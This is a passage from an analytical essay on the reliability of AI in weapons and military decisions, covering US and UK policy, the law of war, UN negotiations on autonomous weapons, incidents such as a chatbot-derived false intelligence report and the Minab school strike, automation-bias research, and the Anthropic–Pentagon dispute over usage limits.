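The Pentagon has a separate policy for weapons that choose their own targets: Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon essentially as described earlier, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

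Its technical requirements are more specific. Developers must verify the hardware and software, test the weapon under realistic conditions, and show that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or ask an operator. It must be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which include attacks on people or objects the operators did not mean to target. After later changes, developers must test again to check that safety features still work.

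The directive uses the word "minimise" but sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements. It also offers no method for sampling the behaviour of an adaptive enemy, and testing on a range cannot sample that behaviour either.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised defences that protect a ship or base against missiles, provided they do not select people as targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, though they still need testing and a legal review. A system in which a language model suggests targets and an officer selects them may therefore avoid the senior review, even if the officer nearly always accepts the suggestion.

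The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so Anthropic had to rely on its contract when it wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous ones. The directive is internal policy, so it can change without a vote in Congress. Its definitions were in dispute in July 2026, when the Pentagon was pushing to integrate AI into weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating them rather than starting again. Changing the definitions could matter more than changing the testing rules, because the definitions determine which weapons get a senior review.

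### Dependable AI in Britain

The British Ministry of Defence issued rules on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The rules apply the ministry's ethical principles, including the requirement that systems perform "within acceptable performance parameters". Organisations within the ministry must appoint a senior officer accountable for responsible AI, and project teams must assess risks throughout a system's life. A 2022 British policy statement rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

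Like the American directive, the British rules set no general error rate, so each project has to choose and justify its own parameters. British projects do this with a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The format suits AI fairly well because developers have to state their assumptions. A safety case for a model that translates captured documents could describe the languages, the kinds of document and the measured rate of serious mistranslation, but one for a model that picks targets in any future war would have to describe an environment that nobody knows yet.

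### What a commander has to foresee

The law of war (international humanitarian law) applies no matter which safety standard a weapon meets. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Three duties matter most here.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge can therefore stop being a military objective within a day. The protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

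Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires attack planners to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

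The words "expected", "anticipated" and "feasible" show that the law does not require zero error. A commander who makes reasonable checks and still hits the wrong building has not necessarily broken the law. But "expected" also means the commander must be able to form an expectation before the attack.

Suppose a commander plans to send 20 autonomous munitions, and reliable tests in similar conditions show that each targets a civilian vehicle 2% of the time. The commander can expect 0.4 strikes on civilian vehicles and weigh that against the military advantage. Now suppose the tests took place in another climate against another army, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. The expected number of such strikes is then anywhere from 0.02 to 10. An attack that would be proportionate at the lower figure could be grossly excessive at the higher one, and the commander has no way to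 tell where in that range the true figure lies.

A commander also needs to know whether the munitions could all err together, which the average number of errors doesn't show. If the 20 munitions err independently at 2%, there is a 67% chance that none of them errs, and several errors at once are unlikely. If they all run the same model and view the same kind of scene, they might all be right 98% of the time and all wrong 2% of the time. The average is 0.4 errors per attack in both cases, but in the second there is a 2% chance of 20 wrongful strikes in one attack.

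Ordinary weapons are also unpredictable in a limited sense, since no gunner knows exactly where the next shell will land. But firing tables describe how shells scatter around the aiming point, and the enemy can't change the physics that determines this scatter. An enemy can change a language model's error rate by influencing its inputs.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines may be more accurate than soldiers. Russia's delegation argued at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that such weapons could significantly reduce the kind of harm the law seeks to limit, and that existing law already covers them, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The accuracy argument has some legal force, because the duty of precautions favours whichever available weapon is likely to harm fewer civilians. But choosing a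 machine on these grounds can't satisfy that duty unless the error rates of both the machine and soldiers in comparable conditions are known.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy. A reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and usually relies on technical evidence from the people who built and tested it.

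The evidence used to approve a rifle stays valid for years, but a language model can change with an update, a new set of documents or different instructions. Soldiers may therefore use a different version from the one a lawyer approved. Testing every release would help, but the reviewer would still have to decide which changes need a new legal opinion.

The reviewer also has to decide which components count as part of the weapon. In September 2026, a group of government experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari compares this wording with earlier drafts, which required the components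 to be functionally integrated. That requirement would have excluded a weather station whose data a missile battery could do without. The new wording requires only that the parts operate together. Sari warns that equipment that is not itself a weapon could now need an Article 36 review because it may feed information into an attack.

This reading could extend to a language model that summarises intelligence for an autonomous drone. A review would make sense, since a false summary can send a drone to the wrong place even when the drone itself works properly. But the same model may answer questions about pay and leave, and its makers may not have designed it for targeting. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said on 4 September that purpose does not decide the matter and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". States can still disagree about when a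 general-purpose model becomes part of a weapon.

The chair also recorded an understanding about groups of targets. If soldiers choose a particular enemy formation, they have determined the specific group themselves. If they give the system a category, such as tanks, and the system identifies which objects belong to that category, it still counts as autonomous. This distinction is sensible because the second case depends on the system classifying objects correctly.

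### Should unpredictable weapons be illegal?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended that states expressly prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the others by type of target, duration, area and scale. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

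What this rule would exclude depends on how "sufficiently" is read. If users must be able to explain why a weapon chose each target, the rule would exclude most neural networks, including image classifiers that involve no randomness and have performed well in tests. If users only need to predict how often and in what circumstances the weapon will err, a narrow system in a controlled area might pass, such as a sea mine that recognises a few types of warship in waters closed to civilian traffic. A general language model that chooses targets from open-ended reports would fail even this weaker test, because no one has shown how to bound its error rate under conditions an enemy controls.

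States have drafted a similar rule in more cautious language. In the *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the GGE on LAWS expert group, states provisionally agreed to prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. They also agreed that states should test such weapons, including in realistic simulations, and review modifications that significantly affect target selection. Another measure would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during the mission, without human intervention.

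The draft contains neither "reliable" nor "predictable". Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at a January 2026 consultation objected to the absence of language on predictability, reliability and traceability that states had accepted earlier. The omission may matter less than it seems, since nobody can anticipate a weapon's effects without knowing something about its reliability. But the draft doesn't set how confident a state must be in anticipating those effects, so a state could claim to have done so after a few simulations.

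In its *Box IV* (2026) statement in March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked states to make the draft's provisions on reviews and testing binding. The draft said only that states "should" carry out these reviews and tests.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations transcript, the report includes a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that each state would carry out weapon reviews only as its existing duties required.

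The convention's member states then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how Russia and the United States weakened the proposal over several days. In the early hours of 21 November, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The agreed text also no longer referred to "prohibitions and restrictions". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

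States have not agreed on the future instrument's legal status, so it may or may not oblige them to show that their weapons are predictable. They also have not agreed on an acceptable rate of wrongful strikes, and the drafts do not specify one. Because the conference works by consensus, either Russia or the United States can block a binding version.

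## How false outputs reach decisions to use force

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and its central claim came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. As far as is known, no generative model controlled a weapon. People passed the false claim from one stage to the next until military aircraft were in the air.

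### The Chinese ship

Israel National News (2026) gives the fullest retelling of CNN's story, in *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military.

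Four sources told CNN that the military planned to intercept the ship, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, which one source said "almost started a war". They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material, and the military called off the boarding.

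All of this comes from anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate comment. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference between commercial and government tools may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal ones are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff".

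As Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, it is also unclear how officials discovered the error. Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer. The chatbot may have stated the claim as fact, which would make it a hallucination in the strict sense. Or it may have written that the cargo was "possibly" nuclear-related, and the word was lost when the analyst had the finding reformatted. Nor does anyone outside the military know whether the chatbot would have given the same answer if asked ten times. Repeated sampling could have exposed the error only if the answers varied.

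### Where someone could have stopped it

The error passed through four stages, and a different check was possible at each:

| Stage | What happened | What could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest and the other sources |
| Report | AI put the finding into standard format | A label on every claim that came from a model, with its source |
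| Plan | Commanders prepared to board the ship | Confirmation from a source that did not depend on the report |
| Order | Officials re-examined the report | This check worked |

The first check was the easiest, since the analyst already had the intelligence about the manifest. By the planning stage, the report had circulated widely, so several officers could have cited it to one another and believed that they had several sources. They would have agreed because they all relied on the same report, just as two channels that run the same software can fail because of the same bug.

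Checks also weaken when reviewers rely on one another. If three reviewers work independently and each catches 80% of false claims, 0.8% of the false claims get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third assume that the first did the work and catch only 20% each, the share rises to about 13% (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 16 times as many.

CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that no standard joint guidelines exist for catching AI mistakes in target selection, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Officials said that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to give leading models to its three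 million civilian and military personnel. If 1% of them each asked one question a day that mattered to an operation, and one answer in 1,000 was false and went unnoticed, there would be 30 such errors a day.

The claim about the ship was also alarming enough to deserve suspicion. Suppose, for illustration, that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and that a model always recognises them but also reports them falsely for one ship in 1,000. Out of 10,000 ships, it will report the one real case and about ten false ones. The model is right about 99.9% of ships, but about ten of its eleven alarms are false. False alarms outnumber real ones whenever the event is much rarer than the error. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, faced such an alarm in 1983, when a computer reported an American missile launch. He treated it as false, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to begin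 with only a handful of missiles.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and most of those killed were children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Earlier reports put the toll at 175 or more.

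The reporting so far points to outdated records as the cause. American databases listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People later reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old imagery, but did not update its entry. Futurism, citing The New York Times, reports that a preliminary inquiry found Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

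This was a systematic failure, because anyone who looked up the building would have got the same wrong answer, as would any program, even one that never hallucinates. More reviewers using the same database would not have helped. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that public information showed a school there, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the entry. A check against an independent source, even an online map, might have caught the error, and some targeting experts want to automate such checks. The US military also has an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it here, though the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

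The dispute over AI's part in the strike concerns the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. Anthropic's Claude model was built into it, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes. This fits the account of old records, because if a database lists the site as a "naval facility", a system can recommend it without inventing anything. No published evidence shows that a model hallucinated, but too little is public to rule it out.

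Some headlines overstate the evidence. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly lists outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian protection staff, and reliance on Maven as contributing factors. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to prevent civilian harm after adopting a plan in 2022, according to Lawfare, so the cuts weakened a human check just as targeting sped up. Officials told The New York Times that the strike ultimately resulted from human error, whatever the inquiry found about the software.

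Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, Keating writes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

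The Pentagon has given no public explanation. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "we're still investigating" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them on 26 November. That day, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that former officials thought the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up.

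### Missiles fired at friendly aircraft

Computer misidentifications led to deaths long before chatbots existed. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. The British Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004) found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules for recognising such missiles were broad, and the jet's flight path matched them. The system that should have identified the jet as friendly was not working. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the Patriot system.

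On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the Americans had mistaken for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reviewed the system's record in its *Patriot System Performance* report (2005). Coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties among dozens of batteries, giving the Patriots millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With two million opportunities, an error rate of one in a million would produce two misidentifications on average.

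Misclassifying the Tornado was a systematic failure, because the same flight path would have matched the same rules again. But engineers could read those rules, see why the jet had matched them and tighten them, which nobody can do with a language model's weights.

Human error and faulty equipment played a larger part in the USS Gettysburg's mistake in December 2024. The cruiser fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, according to Air Force Times's account of the Navy's investigation. One destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the other missed by one or two plane-lengths. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share information had been down for about three hours earlier that evening, and the equipment for telling friend from foe had been faulty for weeks. The cruiser's crew thought that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed,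 so they labelled the returning jets "unknown". After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a halt.

The equipment faults may have been random failures, but two safeguards had deteriorated at the same time, and the people relying on them didn't know it. Investigators blamed rushed training and poor communication as well as the equipment, and found that the incident was entirely avoidable.

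### The 10% attributed to Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a machine-learning system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It was a classifier and did not write text. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army let officers rely on it after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found it right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

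The Israeli military rejected this account. It told The Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

No outsider has audited the 10% error rate. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. How many of them the army attacked would depend on the human check, which the two sides describe very differently. A sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate an error rate of 10%, but finding the people wrongly listed requires checking each person on the list. Spending 20 seconds confirming that the target is a man would catch almost none of these errors.

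### Automation bias

People tend to trust automated systems too much and to overlook problems the systems have not flagged, which psychologists call automation bias. An early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually announced events. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, although the gauges showed them correctly. Students without an aid missed 3%.

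Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school ran a newer test with a chatbot in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Time pressure changed the overall scores, but people's accuracy still depended on whether the chatbot was right. This was also true when the researchers paid people for right answers and told them how they had done.

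The rise in confidence suggests that many users didn't notice the AI's errors, although Defense One (2026) reports that they rely on it "even when they know it's wrong". The same figures also help explain why an organisation might adopt such a tool anyway. If accuracy rises by 25 points when the AI is right and falls by 15 when it is wrong, average accuracy improves as long as the AI is right more than 37.5% of the time. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would improve the average by 23 points, but on the 5% of questions it gets wrong, people would do worse than they would have done alone.

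These were ordinary volunteers answering puzzles, and a trained analyst might be more careful. Horowitz and Kahn tested a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced. Giving chatbots to a large workforce with only a little training could therefore put many people in the group most prone to over-reliance.

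A February 2026 paper from Princeton, which Defense One also describes, found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users creates false confidence and reinforces existing biases. An analyst who asks whether a cargo could be nuclear-related may therefore get a more worrying answer than one who asks what the cargo is.

### Polished errors and little time

A false sentence from a language model looks just like a true one. It lacks the visible signs of failure that a broken sensor often gives, such as a blank screen or a reading that stays at zero or jumps to an impossible value.

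Readers also use good presentation as evidence of careful work. Suppose that before AI, analysts wrote equal numbers of careful and careless reports, and that 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones were well formatted. A well-formatted report was then three times as likely to be careful as careless. If AI formats every report perfectly, formatting no longer separates the two, but readers may keep trusting it out of habit. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) observes that the second use of AI in the ship case produced the kind of document that decision-makers usually treat as reliable. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to explain where their information came from, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data come from.

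People can miss a visible fault, as happened with the Gettysburg's data link. But someone who suspects an outage can test the link in seconds, while someone who doubts a sentence about a ship's cargo has to go back to the sources, which takes longer. Suppose that a reviewer needs ten minutes on average to find an error, and that the chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long the reviewer has already searched. The chance of finding it within *t* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10). That gives 95% for half an hour, about 10% for the Patriot crew's single minute and about 3% for the 20 seconds described in the Lavender report.

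The ship was moving slowly, so officials had time to reread the report. On the first day of the Iran war, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. Officers had probably prepared many of those targets well in advance, so this rate doesn't show how long they spent on each one. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours, which 21 people working around the clock could do in a day. A commander who assigns enough people can therefore check targets without slowing the strikes. Semafor reports that Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. If planning speeds up but the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets less of their time.

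### Tests on military and intelligence tasks

Few published tests measure how often language models state falsehoods in military work. Many of the best-known tests instead measure how readily models escalate a simulated crisis. The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven concern image recognition and date from 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may do better, but the drop is a clear example of distribution shift.

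*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested whether three language models could extract facts from 350 reports about hacking campaigns, such as which group was responsible and which software flaws it had used. On reports of realistic length, the models were not accurate enough to rely on. They were also overconfident and gave inconsistent answers when asked again. The models dated from 2024, so current ones would probably make fewer errors. EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for armed forces, reported in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) that a small model trained on military documents roughly matched GPT-5 on the company's own tests of combat, medical and cyber tasks. This result does not show that either model is accurate enough for a decision to use force.

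None of these tests included the officers who would read the output. An exercise could include them by giving them model-written reports with planted falsehoods and counting how many of the falsehoods reached a simulated order. If the officers caught all of 60 planted falsehoods, the 3/*n* rule would put the share they miss below about 5%, with 95% confidence. That bound would apply only to falsehoods of the same kind and to officers with the same amount of time.

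## The dispute over generative AI in weapons

No one has published an error rate for a generative model that makes combat decisions, so people disagree about what armies should do without that figure. Some want to keep these models out of weapons until engineers can predict their errors. Others would accept a model as soon as it makes errors less often than a soldier does. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, went to court over a related disagreement.

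### A prohibition until errors are predictable

Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, wants governments to ban generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon, whether on board or from a distance. The ban would last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have physical test ranges. It would also cover targeting, including models that only propose targets.

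The main argument concerns uncertainty. Cummings ranks the reasoning a drone needs in four levels. The drone uses skill to keep its balance and follows rules to photograph an assigned area. It needs knowledge to form a new plan when no rule fits the situation, and expertise when facts are missing and no option is clearly right. Conventional software and older kinds of machine learning handle skills and rules well, but combat often demands knowledge and expertise.

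In 1991, for example, the United States bombed an Iraqi factory whose sign said in English that it made baby milk. The Americans called the sign a ruse and said the factory made biological weapons, and people still argue about what it made. Whoever decides on such a strike has to consider what the factory used to make, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and why the sign was in English. Some developers hope that a language model can supply this judgement. Cummings objects that the model adds to the uncertainty, because the operator must also work out whether it has invented something. Human supervision doesn't solve the problem, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and more prone to automation bias.

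The factory is a poor example of people doing better than AI, since people chose that target and may have been wrong. But the point about added uncertainty is sound, because an officer who doubts a colleague's report can ask how the colleague knows, while a model's false answer may have no source.

### What self-driving cars show

There are no public data on generative AI in weapons, so Cummings looks at self-driving cars. In March 2023 a Cruise self-driving car hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car's sensors had detected the bus, but its software had in effect filtered out the rear section. In the federal crash data, about 10% of crashes happen because the car misses an object, and about twice as many because it brakes for an object that isn't there and is hit from behind. Trucks have also reversed into self-driving cars at junctions because the cars did not back up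 to make room.

Cummings calls the non-existent objects hallucinations, but the cars did not use generative AI, so they offer only an analogy to it. Their record has since improved. Cummings argued in 2025 that every such car needed direct human oversight because it could not cope with uncertainty. Waymo's cars still get remote help, but by the company's count they now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles. Engineers still can't predict each phantom object. A machine can therefore become acceptable without a theory of its hallucinations if someone has measured how often it fails in the place where it operates.

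This weakens the case for requiring such a theory in settings as stable as city streets. It weakens that case much less in war, where nobody can collect hundreds of millions of miles of comparable experience and an enemy keeps changing the conditions.

### Capability figures that have dated

Many of the paper's figures come from studies of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In those studies, GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts and found routes in 10% to 15%. Its hallucination rate was 29% in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis. Cummings also cites hallucination rates of 33% to 79% that OpenAI reported for its newest models at the time. She writes that generative AI cannot reliably do mathematics on its own.

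OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that the statement about mathematics is no longer true, and the Gemini 4 results show that the hallucination rates are out of date. GPT-4's planning results are weak evidence about agents that helped to build a competitive verification program in two months.

The argument holds without these numbers because it depends on errors being unpredictable, even if they are rare. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 58% to 1%. An operator still does not know which outputs are wrong, or whether smoke, a new enemy vehicle or a planted document has raised the rate to 50% today. But Cummings's broader statement that generative AI is "inherently unreliable" is now too strong. Generative AI's reliability in combat is unknown, and good results elsewhere do not establish it.

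### Learning from real use

Cummings considers one objection to the prohibition, that systems built on neural networks mature only through real use. Developers did not know how common phantom braking was until cars were on public roads. If companies could use generative AI in weapons only in simulation, they would take far longer to discover hidden faults and might never make the systems good enough. Cummings accepts this and proposes test ranges and a national research programme on hallucinations.

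The paper also compares development times. The military worked on modern drones for 30 years before it first deployed the Predator in 1995. GPT-3 went on sale in 2020, six years after the research paper that Cummings treats as the start of generative AI, and with no military development. Development time is a poor measure of testing, though, because millions of people use chatbots every day and report their faults. Very little of that use resembles combat, which is a more serious problem than the short development time.

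Armies could collect more relevant data by recording which targets a model would have chosen while people make the decisions, and later comparing the two sets of choices. The model's errors would harm nobody because it would not control weapons. The comparison would not show how an enemy adapts once the model does control them, and investigators often cannot find out who was in a building.

Cummings takes a softer position in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation. Cummings still describes generative AI as highly unsuitable for weapons, but prefers strict testing and governance to bans for AI-enabled weapons in general, because AI has so many civilian uses. That is a weak reason, since a ban on one military use would not prevent civilian use.

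The two proposals, a prohibition and a testing rule, may lead to the same result. If no generative model can pass a strict test, both keep such models out of weapons. If no adequate test exists, a prohibition still keeps them out by default, while a testing rule may let them in after an inadequate test.

The major powers might not accept a prohibition. In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), Boulanin considers a pause until researchers can properly evaluate these models' reliability. Boulanin grants that one could call this reasonable, but expects the United States, China and Russia to reject it, partly because each would doubt that the others were complying. Boulanin therefore recommends reducing the risks instead. That is a judgement about politics and does not make the weapons any safer. States have also knowingly deployed unreliable technology before. Boulanin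 mentions Soviet satellites that often failed, but which the government wanted in orbit to show that it had them.

Boulanin also describes what armies might gain. An ordinary classifier detects separate objects, such as a person and a rifle. A model trained on both text and images might recognise how they relate, for example that a soldier has put the rifle down and is surrendering. It could also speak to the soldier. But current models handle many languages and accents poorly, and a model trained on data from too few cultures might mistake a gesture of surrender for a threat.

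### Anthropic's limit

Anthropic objects to a narrower use, in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. (The Department of War is the current administration's name for the Defense Department.) He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them today. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

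Anthropic's best argument is that it has studied how its models fail. In a January 2026 email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" (quoted in US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

But Amodei's statement gave no error rate or test that would change Anthropic's mind, so the Pentagon had no specific evidence it could produce to satisfy the company. The limit also doesn't cover the many military uses of AI in which a person makes the final decision. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, and Claude was part of the Maven system that suggested targets in Iran. As far as anyone outside the military knows, people made the final decisions in both the Chinese ship and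 the Minab cases, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented either.

### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

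Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the talks in a podcast, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said he asked what would happen if the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and Anthropic offered an exception. When he asked about a drone swarm, it offered another. Michael concluded that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. He also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

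Michael's objection to case-by-case approval is strong, because nobody can negotiate an exception in 90 seconds. A contract could meet it by permitting whole classes of use in advance, such as missile defence. Another argument is democratic, since voters can remove a government but not a software company's management. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a military cannot plan properly if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

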